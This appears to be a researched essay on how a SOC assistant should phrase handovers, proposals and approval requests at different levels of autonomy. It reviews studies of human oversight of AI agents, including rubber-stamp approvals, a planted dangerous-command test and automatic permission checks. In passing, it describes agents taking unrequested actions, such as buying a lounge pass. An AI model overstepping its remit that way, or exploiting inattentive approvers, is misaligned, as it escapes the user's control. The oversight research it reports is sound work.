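Pairs that develop their own language can talk quickly and about anything, but a third person may not follow them. Fixed phrases work for anyone who has learned them, provided someone foresaw the situation. Sometimes, though, ordinary phrases can be combined to handle an unusual situation. When an aircraft with a generator problem had to return to its gate, one controller in Cardosi's recordings gave a seven-part instruction made largely of ordinary phrases such as "turn left" and "hold short".

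A change of shift makes both approaches harder, because the person who knows the most is about to go home. Suppose the night analyst is handing over the alert from the payroll server. The backup team has confirmed that it moved the backup to 02:00, which explains why the command ran at 02:14. But the command also contacted an unfamiliar outside address. The analyst blocked the address until 09:00 and left the server connected because it has to run payroll that morning. If the backup team doesn't recognise the address by 08:30, the day analyst should disconnect the server. A colleague has also mentioned that a contractor will test a script under the same account tonight.

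Over several months, the night analyst and the assistant have started using "parked" for an alert that stays open while someone outside the SOC checks a fact. In free language, the note might read: "Payroll alert parked. Timing's fine, backup team checking the address. Contractor on that account tonight." An assistant with a memory of earlier shifts could probably explain "parked", but the day analyst might take it to mean that the alert is closed or the server is offline, and see no reason to ask. The note also leaves out the block and the 08:30 deadline, details that the night analyst and the assistant both had.

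With a fixed form, the same handover looks like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Alert and status | 4417, payroll server, open |
| Confirmed | Backup now starts at 02:00 |
| Not confirmed | Who owns the outside address |
| Actions in force | Address blocked until 09:00; server still connected |
| Next step | Day analyst calls the backup team before 08:30 |
| Condition | Disconnect the server only if the team doesn't recognise the address |
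| Anything else | Contractor testing a script under the backup account tonight |

Nobody may leave a field blank, because the reader couldn't tell whether the writer had forgotten the question. As with the navigator's altitude limits, writing "none" shows that the writer considered it.

The day analyst then reads back the last four entries. If the day analyst says "disconnect the server at 08:30", the night analyst can restore the missing condition before leaving, and the payroll will run. The assistant can check the firewall to confirm when the block ends, but it can't check the condition that way, because only the night analyst knew it until it went into the form.

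The form captured the contractor's test only because its last field, "Anything else", was open-ended. Nobody on the day shift knew enough to ask about the test, which could set off the same alert the following night. If contractors keep coming up in that field, the team can add a separate one for them. But each new field makes the readback longer, and pilots made disproportionately many mistakes on long messages.

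## What an assistant should say at each level of autonomy

What an assistant should communicate depends on its level of autonomy, which is how much it may do before a person must decide or approve. The handover form, for example, leaves the day analyst to decide whether to disconnect the payroll server. If the assistant could disconnect it on its own, the analyst would need a different message, such as a warning beforehand or a note afterwards on how to reconnect it.

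### Scales of autonomy

The best-known scale of autonomy has ten levels. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces it to Sheridan and Verplank, who devised it for remotely controlled undersea machines. At level 1 the machine gives no help, and at level 10 it acts by itself and ignores the person.

A system may be independent in one part of a job and not in another, which a single number for its autonomy does not show. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore distinguish between collecting information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The Companion, the assistant at the university SOC, collected and analysed information by itself but could not carry out any action. Parasuraman and his co-authors also point out that automation changes what people do rather than merely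 replacing them. For example, an analyst who no longer searches the logs has to judge whether the assistant searched the right ones.

Mohsin and colleagues modelled the 0-to-4 scale that they applied to CyberAlly on the levels of self-driving cars. They calculate the autonomy that suits a task as

A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T)

where C is the complexity of the task, R is its risk, T is the analyst's trust in the assistant, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. C, R and T each run from 0 to 1. Suppose that both weights are 0.5 and trust is 0.5. Isolating an ordinary laptop, with a complexity and risk of 0.4, gives A = 0.8, which is level 3. Isolating a payroll server, with a complexity of 0.8 and a risk of 1, gives A = 0.55. That is level 2, so the assistant would need approval.

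In the formula, when trust is 1, A is also 1 whatever the risk, so an assistant that analysts trusted completely could take down the payroll server without asking. Mohsin and colleagues calculate trust from the assistant's explanations, track record and uncertainty. But a perfect record on laptops is weak evidence about servers, and an outage does the same damage however much anyone trusts the assistant. A safer rule would also cap autonomy for the riskiest actions.

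Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the user's role:

- An operator directs the work, and the agent helps when asked or offers suggestions. This is narrower than the usual sense of the word.
- A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent, and can take over any part of it.
- A consultant gives advice and preferences while the agent leads.
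- An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs permission for a consequential action.
- An observer can read the activity log and switch the agent off, but has no other control.

Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as a design choice, separate from its ability. A developer can require even a very capable agent to ask before every action.

How an assistant should word its messages depends mainly on whether the user acts as a consultant or an approver. In their example, an agent preparing a report on the economics of AI might ask a consultant what the report needs to do, but with an approver it picks a format and asks only for confirmation. The SOC scale includes approval but has no clear place for consultation, although analysts often know local facts that the assistant lacks.

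### One infected laptop

Suppose a monitoring tool detects that a password-stealing program on an employee's laptop has started sending data to an unfamiliar address. Isolating the laptop cuts all its network connections except the one the security team uses to control it. This stops the theft but also prevents the employee from working. The table shows a suitable message at each SOC level.

| SOC level | Kind of message | Example |
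|---|---|---|
| 0: the analyst does everything | Answer | "This program copies passwords saved in the browser. Laptop 208 began sending data to an unfamiliar address at 10:38." |
| 1: the assistant recommends | Proposal | "I recommend isolating laptop 208, which is running a password stealer. The user is on a video call and will be cut off." |
| 2: the assistant acts after approval | Approval request | "May I isolate laptop 208? It is running a password stealer and sending data out. I could not check whether this is an authorised test. Until someone replies, it will stay connected." |
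| 3: the assistant acts, with exceptions | Report of an exception | "I isolated laptop 208 at 10:41. The stolen passwords include one for the payroll server, which I may not isolate. Please decide whether to disconnect it." |
| 4: the assistant handles the whole incident | Summary afterwards | "I isolated laptop 208 at 10:41, removed a password stealer, reset the user's passwords and reconnected the laptop at 11:30. No other computer had contacted the same address. The evidence is in ticket 5120." |

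Strictly, level 0 has no AI at all, so the table stretches it to include an assistant that only answers questions.

The proposal and the approval request contain much the same facts, but after a proposal the analyst still has to isolate the laptop, while an approval request needs only a single click. This makes it easy to agree without thinking, so the request should include the main reason to refuse, which here is the possibility of an authorised test.

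The effect of not replying also depends on the level. At level 2, the laptop stays connected until someone replies, and an analyst who thinks the assistant has already dealt with it may leave it connected for hours. At level 3, the laptop is already offline, so a missing reply affects only the payroll server. Any message that needs a reply should make clear what will happen without one.

The exception report is short because the analyst has nothing to decide about the laptop. If the assistant sent a full account of every laptop it isolated, the analyst could easily miss the one question about the payroll server. The full account belongs in the ticket, where the analyst can find it later. This record matters even more at level 4, because it may be the only way to find out that the assistant isolated the wrong laptop.

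### Acting, asking or waiting

Even at a fixed level of autonomy, an assistant that may isolate laptops needs a way to decide when the evidence is strong enough and when to ask first. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz proposed choosing the option with the best expected result. His example was LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft's Outlook email program. It estimated from each email how likely the user was to want to schedule something, then opened the calendar, asked the user or did nothing.

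Horvitz gives each outcome a value between 0 and 1, but for the laptop it is simpler to count minutes lost. Suppose that wrongly isolating it costs 60 minutes, failing to isolate it when necessary costs 240, and asking costs 5. The right decision costs nothing, and the analyst always answers correctly. If p is the probability that isolation is right, the expected costs are:

- acting: 60(1 − p)
- waiting: 240p
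- asking: 5

Asking is better than waiting when 240p is more than 5, which means p is above about 0.02. It is better than isolating the laptop when 60(1 − p) is more than 5, which means p is below about 0.92. The assistant should therefore wait when p is below 0.02, isolate the laptop when p is above 0.92, and ask in between. If it could not ask, it should isolate the laptop whenever p was above 0.2, because a missed infection is four times as bad as a needless isolation.

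The range for asking is wide because the example assumes a perfect analyst. If the analyst instead approves every request, the assistant isolates the laptop whether or not that is right, so the expected loss from asking is 60(1 − p) + 5 minutes. This is always 5 minutes more than the loss from acting at once, and asking prevents no mistakes.

| Probability that isolation is right | Act | Wait | Ask a perfect analyst | Ask an analyst who approves everything |
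|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 59.4 | 2.4 | 5 | 64.4 |
| 0.20 | 48 | 48 | 5 | 53 |
| 0.50 | 30 | 120 | 5 | 35 |
| 0.95 | 3 | 228 | 5 | 8 |

Feng and colleagues call this habit "rubber stamping" and list it among the unsolved problems of the approver role. More approval requests do not help if the analyst isn't checking them.

Most analysts fall between these extremes. If the analyst approves every correct isolation and stops half of the wrong ones, asking is best for p between about 0.13 and 0.83. If the analyst stops fewer than about one wrong isolation in ten, asking is never best. An organisation could estimate the share of wrong isolations its analysts stop by having colleagues review a sample of past requests without seeing the original decisions.

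A slow reply also changes when the assistant should ask. Suppose the delay adds 40 minutes of cleanup whenever the laptop really is infected. If the analyst is always right, asking then takes an average of 5 + 40p minutes, and the assistant should act without asking once p is above 0.55. An assistant might therefore reasonably ask at noon but act alone at 3 a.m., when nobody is watching the queue.

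The rule depends on a good estimate of p. LookOut based its estimates on about 1,000 example emails and kept learning from the user's actions. A language model can produce a figure such as 95% without any such data. If isolation is right in only 70% of the cases the model rates at 95%, the model will act and lose an average of 18 minutes, when asking would have lost 5.

Horvitz also describes two ways to make mistakes less disruptive. LookOut delayed its offers of help when an email was long, because users needed time to read it. When it could not work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week instead of guessing. An assistant that is unsure about the laptop could similarly block only the unfamiliar address, which would disrupt the employee's work less than isolating the laptop completely.

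### An agent that adjusts its own autonomy

*An Evaluation of Situational Autonomy for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) tested an agent that switched between asking and acting. Fifty people each played three eight-minute rounds of a computer game, sorting deliveries in an office with one of five agents. Only the person could pick up documents, and only the agent could supply their labels. Either could answer the doorbell, but the person could not always see that it was ringing.

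The adaptive agent followed fixed rules. If it was confident which label the person needed, it brought it; otherwise, it asked. It answered the door itself when the person was not well placed to. Like Horvitz's rules, these accounted for the agent's confidence and the consequences of failure. They also accounted for what the person seemed to be doing, who was better at the task, and whether the person would have to change plans.

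| Agent | What it did when its task needed to change | Messages in 30 rounds | Replies | Average team score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No autonomy | Stopped or carried on | 0 | None | 206 |
| Low | Asked what to do | 2,181 | People reacted to 27% | 197 |
| Moderate | Suggested an action and waited | 1,134 | People accepted 66% | 203 |
| High | Acted | 140 | People answered 22 messages | 211 |
| Adaptive | Asked, suggested or acted | 622 | People accepted 42% | 220 |

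Teams with the adaptive agent had the highest average score, and the researchers conclude that they performed best, but the differences in score were not statistically significant and only ten people worked with each agent. Teams with the high-autonomy and adaptive agents accepted significantly more deliveries than the other teams. Participants also rated the adaptive agent the most intelligent, although its rating differed significantly only from that of the agent with no autonomy.

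The low-autonomy agent asked a question roughly every seven seconds, and people responded to only about a quarter of its questions. Some participants missed questions because they were busy, and others disliked switching from keyboard to mouse to answer. People responded much more often to the moderate-autonomy agent, which sent half as many messages and proposed a specific action in each. The experiment can't separate the effects of fewer messages and specific proposals, but both are reasons for an assistant to work out a proposal before it interrupts.

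Participants especially disliked suggestions to change their own work. These were the only messages from the high-autonomy agent that needed an answer, and people mostly ignored them. One participant was already on the way to the door when the agent suggested answering it. An assistant in a SOC could make the same mistake by telling an analyst to check a log they already have open.

### Do language model agents ask when a request is unclear?

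The office agent's designers chose in advance when it should ask, but a language model has to notice for itself that a request leaves something out. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) tested this by removing details from descriptions of software faults in an established set of programming tasks. The agent could question a program that simulated the user and had the full description. The models usually did not ask without encouragement. Even with it, they struggled to tell incomplete descriptions from complete ones, and changing the instructions helped only somewhat.

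Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, similarly found that models given only instructions either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. They therefore trained a model with two rewards. The first taught it when to ask and depended on whether the request was ambiguous. The second taught it what to ask and measured how much the user's reply raised the probability of the correct answer.

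How often an agent asks questions is a poor measure of how well it judges when to ask. An agent that questions every request will catch all the vague ones, but it will also interrupt people whose requests were clear. *CLEAT* (2026) reports that an agent trained to ask clarifying questions did so for 85.6% of vague instructions, and chose correctly between asking and answering on 84% of all instructions, vague and clear. Both figures were the highest among the methods compared, but some methods that asked at similar rates differed considerably in how well they judged when to ask.

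An assistant should also ask only questions whose answers could change what it does. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the laptop is infected, a 20% chance that a colleague is testing malware on it, and a 10% chance of some other false alarm. Isolating it at once has an expected loss of 18 minutes. If the assistant first asks whether anyone is testing malware on the laptop, and leaves it alone when the answer is yes, it will be wrong in only 10% of cases. It can then expect to lose 11 minutes, 6 from wrongly isolating the laptop and 5 from asking. If it asks which department owns the laptop and would isolate it whatever the answer, the expected loss is 23 minutes.

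Researchers have turned this idea into training methods in slightly different ways. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) scores a question by how far the reply moves the model's beliefs towards the user's true goal. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) scores it by its expected effect on the final result. The second measure seems better suited to a busy SOC. A reply that raises the assistant's estimate of the probability of infection from 0.95 to 0.99 brings that estimate closer to the truth, but it doesn't change the result, because the assistant would have isolated the laptop anyway.

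Training seems to help. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, it brought results substantially closer to what users wanted, in experiments with simulated and real people. The researchers attribute the gain to better interaction rather than better guessing. They also varied how patient the simulated users were, which matters because real users may stop answering.

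Other tests make the user's part too easy. The simulated user in *Ambig-SWE* has the full description, whereas participants in the office game ignored most of the low-autonomy agent's questions. *Asking What Matters* (2026), another study of programming tasks with a simulated user, partly addresses this by training models to consider whether a user could answer the question. An analyst can probably find out whether a colleague is testing malware, but will rarely know which version of a password stealer is on the laptop, so the assistant should look up the version itself.

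### Does more explanation build trust?

An assistant that acts without asking can still explain what it is doing. Hauptman, Schelble and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of autonomy and explanation together in *Understanding the influence of AI autonomy on AI explainability levels*. Forty-four people, most with some experience in computing or networking, each set up a small simulated network with what they thought was an AI agent but was actually a researcher following a script. The participant connected the cables, and the "agent" configured the devices.

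The agent asked some participants for permission before every action, while for the others it announced each action and went ahead. Everyone completed one exercise with an agent that explained a lot, showing its commands and giving reasons for them, and one with an agent that explained little, reporting only when it started and finished a task. The order of the two exercises varied. Participants then rated the agent on scales from 1 to 5.

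| Rating | Explained more | Explained less |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 1.77 | 1.96 |
| Competence | 1.67 | 1.84 |

Both differences were statistically significant. Autonomy did not significantly affect either rating, and neither autonomy nor explanation significantly affected how well participants felt they followed or understood the agent's actions. Hauptman and colleagues write in one sentence that participants found the more autonomous agent significantly more competent, but their test does not support this.

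They conclude that people trusted the agent less when it explained more, perhaps because its messages interrupted them. This conclusion depends on which end of the rating scale meant agreement. According to the paper, 1 meant "strongly disagree" and 5 meant "strongly agree". If so, the average participant disagreed that the agent could complete its tasks. That would be surprising, because a person was carrying out those tasks from a rehearsed script and the exercises were for beginners. In the office game, even the agent with no autonomy scored 3.6 out of 5 for being capable.

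Ratings this low would make more sense if 1 had meant "strongly agree". Trust would then be 4.23 for the agent that explained more and 4.04 for the other, reversing the main finding. Hauptman and colleagues do not explain the low averages, so this is only a suspicion. They offer the anonymised data on request, which could show whether it is right. Until someone checks, the experiment is a weak reason to make an assistant explain less.

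The lack of an effect from autonomy is also only weak evidence that autonomy doesn't matter. Each participant experienced only one level of autonomy, which made the comparison between levels less sensitive than the one for explanation. The task was simple and safe, and people may care much more about giving permission when the agent can disconnect a payroll server.

### What people wanted explained, and when

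Twelve of the participants later joined one of two design sessions. They imagined working on a university's IT help team with an AI that changed the settings of devices on the network. During a security incident, the AI would start with almost full autonomy and have less once the team began to contain the attack.

They wanted to know which data the AI had used and how it had reached its decision, more than which task it was doing. They also wanted to see how confident it was. One suggested that when its confidence was above a set figure, the AI could act and then report the result, which is close to Horvitz's rule. Another wanted the team and the AI to use words the same way. For example, a "computer security survey" could mean a technical examination to one colleague and a questionnaire to another.

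Participants preferred explanations in the chat channels and ticketing system that the team already used. They wanted more explanation when an action was risky, complex or unfamiliar, and less when they had heard the same thing before. Almost all rejected the idea that the amount should simply rise or fall with autonomy, but they wanted a fuller written record as autonomy rose, so they could reconstruct what had happened if something went wrong.

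These wishes are compatible if the assistant separates its messages from its records. When it isolates a laptop for the tenth time that month, it may only need to write one line in the chat and put the evidence in the ticket. A new analyst might need the reasons in the chat as well. Hauptman and colleagues recommend giving an AI more autonomy only where it can leave a lasting written explanation. By that rule, an assistant on a disconnected computer would have to work at a lower level of autonomy, because its chat might disappear afterwards.

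### What practitioners would hand over

Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, asked people who work in security operations centres which tasks a language model should do. Between January 2025 and April 2026 they interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations: seven analysts, nine security engineers, six managers and three people who test defences by attacking them. Each participant placed possible uses on a grid by how valuable and how feasible they seemed.

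Writing incident reports and summarising news about threats did well on both counts. One SOC was testing automatic report writing when interviewed and later put it into regular use. Most practitioners did not want to hand over detection or incident analysis. They thought a model with access to past alerts would be useful for triage, but a majority preferred that it assist analysts rather than replace them.

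Their main fear was that an attack would go unnoticed because an analyst had relied on the model. Most wanted models to err towards false alarms and leave the final check to a person. The laptop example supports erring towards false alarms, since a missed infection costs four times as much as a needless isolation. But leaving the final check to a person works only if that person has time to do it, and false alarms already take up much of an analyst's day.

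Many practitioners blamed poor answers more on missing local information than on the model. One manager's model kept reporting the nightly backups as possible data theft, because large encrypted transfers at night look suspicious to anyone who does not know the schedule. If that model could have isolated servers by itself, it could have stopped the backups. Better access to local records might therefore do more than a better model to justify greater autonomy.

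These are opinions, mostly from Western Europeans interested in language models, and Thurner and colleagues did not test how well the models performed. Models also improved considerably over the 15 months of interviews, so some of the doubts about technical ability may be out of date. The doubts about missing information and responsibility will probably last longer. One manager asked whether the analyst, the manager or the vendor would be to blame for a model's mistake.

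Practitioners disagreed most clearly about letting a model respond to attacks. One analyst considered automatic action too risky. Another thought delay was worse, because an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. At one company with more than 150,000 employees, a model already handled part of the response to "impossible traveller" alerts, which occur when an account logs in from two distant places within an implausibly short time.

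The two analysts may have had different actions in mind. If wrongly locking an account wastes 10 minutes and asking still takes 5, the assistant should act alone whenever it is more than 50% sure the lock is right. If wrongly isolating a critical server wastes 600 minutes, it should ask unless it is more than 99% sure. A SOC could sensibly apply both rules to the same assistant.

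## How supervision changes as operators gain experience

The rule for acting, asking or waiting assumes that the analyst judges every request equally well. But after approving isolations for months, an analyst may read each request less closely, or may stop approving individual actions and supervise the assistant differently. Most of the evidence comes from software development, where agents were first widely used.

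### Four ways to supervise an agent

An operator can approve each action, approve a plan, watch the agent and interrupt it, or review the finished work. Each method needs the operator's attention at a different time, and many people combine them.

| What the operator does | When it needs attention | What the operator has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Approves each action | At every request, often in the middle of other work | What this command will do |
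| Approves a plan | Once, before the work starts | Whether the steps suit the task and whether any are missing |
| Watches and interrupts | The whole time | Whether the agent is going wrong, with no message to raise the question |
| Reviews the result | In one long stretch at the end | Whether the work is right, including parts the operator never saw |

Approving an action takes only seconds, but the requests add up. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a developer complains of having to click something every ten seconds. The requests can also be hard to judge because, as *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out, they show a command and not its effect on the user's files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever that script contains.

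A plan takes time to read, and the agent may still depart from it after the operator approves it. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, and several of them judged the finished work partly by how good the plan had looked.

Reviewing an agent's code can be the most demanding part of supervising it. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers about ten supervision tasks. Fifty-nine percent rated understanding and reviewing code they had not written as very or extremely demanding, a higher share than for any other task. Even so, 83% said that agents had reduced their workload.

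### What Anthropic recorded

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses records from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands for developers. At the time, Claude Code asked permission before each action unless the user changed the settings.

Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among experienced users. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds.

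The agent also stopped by itself. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on the most complex tasks it asked more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic had its Claude model classify the reasons in a sample of 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns. The table lists the most common reasons.

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
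|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To correct it or supply missing technical context | 32% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | The user had enough help to carry on alone | 7% |
| To get missing passwords or access | 12% | The user wanted to take the next step personally | 7% |
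| To get approval before acting | 11% | The user changed the requirements | 5% |

Users interrupted mostly to supply facts or corrections, much as analysts have to give an assistant local facts it lacks. When the agent stopped on its own, it was to get approval only about one time in nine. The agent asked questions more often on hard tasks, which suggests that it has some sense of when it is unsure. But hard tasks also leave more to ask about, and Anthropic acknowledges that some of the questions may have been unnecessary or badly timed.

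### Do experienced users watch more closely?

Anthropic infers that new users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. It takes these interventions as a sign of "some form of active monitoring". In *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, The Decoder interprets the same figures less favourably, saying that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

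Another possible cause of the rise in interruptions is that people who keep using an agent differ from those who stop. The curve for automatic approval covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published it had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have worked differently from the start. For example, if one newcomer in five uses automatic approval in 40% of sessions from the first day and the others use it in 15%, the average among newcomers is 20%. If only the first group reaches 750 sessions, the average at that point will be 40%, although nobody has changed their behavior.

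This is plausible because Wu and colleagues found that differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave agents, while the type of activity explained 2.1%. The survey doesn't show whether the developers already differed when they began, but following the same users from their first session would.

Longer turns could also explain the rise, because they leave more time to interrupt. If the chance of an interruption each minute stays the same, making turns about 1.8 times as long is enough to raise the rate from 5% to 9%. Experienced users may well set longer tasks, and Anthropic suggests that harder tasks would need more human input. Interruptions per minute of work would be a better measure than interruptions per turn.

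Default settings probably account for some of the change in approval. Everyone started with manual approval, so use of the automatic setting could rise simply because people discovered it. Switching also changes how users can object. With manual approval, they can refuse a request, but with automatic approval they can only interrupt. Interruptions could therefore rise even if users objected less often overall.

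An interruption also doesn't show that anyone was watching, because a developer who comes back from a meeting and finds the agent stuck will interrupt it too. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, observed 19 developers at work and treat monitoring an agent and waiting for it as separate stages of supervision. Anthropic's figures don't distinguish between the two.

Interviews and surveys differ on how closely people watch agents work. The developers who spoke to Dhanorkar and colleagues in mid-2025 rarely watched their agents, and most never read the agent's reasoning unless something prompted them to. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. They also tended to give agents small tasks, which left little to watch. By contrast, 69% of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions on oversight in 2026 said they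 interrupted, redirected or stopped agents during a task. But 40% said they let agents run with little monitoring. Respondents could choose several answers, and some chose both, presumably because they supervise some tasks more closely than others.

Experienced users approve fewer actions in advance, but it is uncertain whether they watch the agent more. Anthropic could test this by having the agent make a harmless mistake and measuring how long new and experienced users take to stop it.

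### Practice with agents and skill at the work

People can become quicker at running agents without becoming better at catching the agents' mistakes. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, with an agent to write the code. In two of the tasks, the code contained a fault that the supplied tests did not catch.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden faults for which the researchers had results. Beginner programmers fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, but the exact percentages mean little because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with agents made no detectable difference, which suggests that a SOC shouldn't assume an analyst is good at checking an assistant just because they have used it for a year.

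Participants' confidence was not a reliable guide either, since they rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where they missed a fault. Those who found the fault spent longer on the task, averaging 10.8 minutes against 5.8, and spent a larger share of that time without typing. A careful reviewer could therefore look idle in a log of clicks and keystrokes.

In two other tasks, the tests failed visibly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults when the fault was in the next task, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small and the tasks differed in difficulty, but they suggest that seeing an agent fail makes people more careful only for a short time.

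### Approving by habit

By August 2026, Anthropic had more evidence about what manual approval achieves. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests for single actions but rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed.

If 97% of the commands were harmless, a perfect reviewer would also have approved 97% of them, so the figure is not proof that anyone was careless. To find out how people respond to a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

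| Who reviewed the planted command | Stopped | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | 143 of 1,053 | 13.6% |
| Automatic check | 937 of 1,053 | 89% |

The check stopped 800 commands that a tester approved. Using both the check and human approval would have stopped 943, only six more than the check alone. However, the comparison covers only dangerous commands, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. It doesn't show how often the check blocks safe commands.

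Testers stopped about 17% of the planted commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one planted command, so these figures compare different people. Habit could explain the drop, but unless Anthropic chose at random when to show the planted command, the testers who had already answered 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so a deleted file would not have harmed them. Developers may be more careful with their own work, so 13.6% could be too low for them. But the testers also knew someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful than usual.

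Developers' accounts suggest that habit affects real work too. A third of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they had become less careful with permission requests over time. One interviewee worried about the requests at first, then "stopped caring" once they began to look alike. The players in the security contest also rejected almost none of their assistant's commands.

Developers who carefully review an agent's code seem about as likely as others to approve its actions without close review. Among those who told Wu and colleagues that they carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. This difference could easily be due to chance. An agent can read a password file or delete data without leaving any trace in the code, but some developers may think that checking the code at the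 end is enough.

Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Of those who were aware of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who were not. The difference remained when the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents, which they needed to do because heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more requests.

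Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a sign of what the user wants, since it may reflect tiredness or a deadline. Otherwise, an assistant that learned from approvals could stop asking about isolations because an analyst clicked "yes" 50 times without reading.

Anthropic responded by changing the default. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans used the automatic check instead of asking about each action, unless the user or an administrator had chosen otherwise. In October, it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. It still advises people to personally review agent actions that could seriously affect live systems.

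Anthropic and its customers as a whole are adapting to each other. Users stopped reading the approval requests, so Anthropic stopped sending most of them, and users will now adjust to that. New users no longer start with manual approval, so if their interruptions still rise with experience, the old default can't be the reason.

### Why plans get more scrutiny than actions

Plans may simply need changing more often, because there are many reasonable ways to write a program and the developer may prefer a different one from the agent's. Some of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed went over a plan with the agent several times, asking, for instance, why it needed two components where one might do. Rejecting a plan can therefore be an ordinary request for a revision. Wu and colleagues found that 65% of developers interrupted agents that had misunderstood the task or taken a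 wrong direction, but only 34% interrupted to prevent a risky command.

This can't be the whole explanation, because people in the tester experiment approved 86% of the planted commands, all of which were dangerous. Anthropic reports no matching test with dangerous plans, so nobody knows whether people would have caught the same danger in a plan.

Repetition may also be a cause, since an agent proposes one plan and then asks for approval of dozens of actions. But testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so tiredness within the session could explain only the further drop. They may have formed the habit of approving commands in earlier work, which the experiment did not measure.

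Plans are also easier to understand, because they describe the work in ordinary language. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested approval requests that described single actions in plain language, including any recipient or amount. In a simulated day, an assistant took 18 actions for people who did not work in software. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve every action stopped 60% of the unrequested ones.

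That is far better than 13.6%, but plain wording is only one possible reason. More than a third of the actions in Yan's study were unrequested, so participants had good reason to stay alert. Eighteen requests are also too few to form much of a habit, and participants needed no technical knowledge to read about a lounge pass.

Another group in the study provides some evidence that repetition is not the main cause. These 35 people first set rules for four kinds of action, choosing whether the assistant should always go ahead, ask first or never act. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. This group saw an average of 11 requests instead of 18, yet approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that saw every request. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel they had already dealt with the risk. The comparison is imperfect because Yan recruited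 some of this group separately, and people saw only the actions they had to review under their own rules. Still, it suggests that sending fewer requests will not by itself make people read them.

An experiment could separate these explanations by showing some people a dangerous step as part of a plan and others the same step, worded identically, as a single request. The researchers would also need to vary how many requests came before that step.

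More scrutiny does not guarantee that people will find an agent's errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three 12-person studies of how people check a web-browsing agent's work. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. In the second study, a flowchart of that process was less helpful for finding errors than two other summaries. The third study tested a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their judgements were not meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident when they missed an error.

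These results suggest that an assistant in a SOC might ask for approval of a whole plan rather than each step. Investigating laptop 208 may take 30 log searches, and an analyst who has to approve each one will soon stop reading the requests. The assistant could instead write: "I will search the laptop's logs from the past week and check which accounts it used. I am assuming that nobody is testing malware on it." The analyst can correct the assumption before the work starts. Isolating the laptop should still need a separate request, because the analyst approved the plan without knowing what the searches would find.

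## How the assistant's wording affects the errors a team makes

When the assistant sends fewer approval requests, the analyst has more time for each one but still has to tell the good requests from the bad. The assistant's wording can help the analyst catch its errors, but it can also lead the analyst to reject correct answers.

### Counting both kinds of mistake

Suppose the assistant answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether an alert is harmless, and the analyst either accepts the answer or reverses it. The team's error rate is then

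E = em + (1 − e)o

where

- e is the assistant's error rate;
- m is the share of its wrong answers that the analyst misses;
- o is the share of its right answers that the analyst wrongly overrides.

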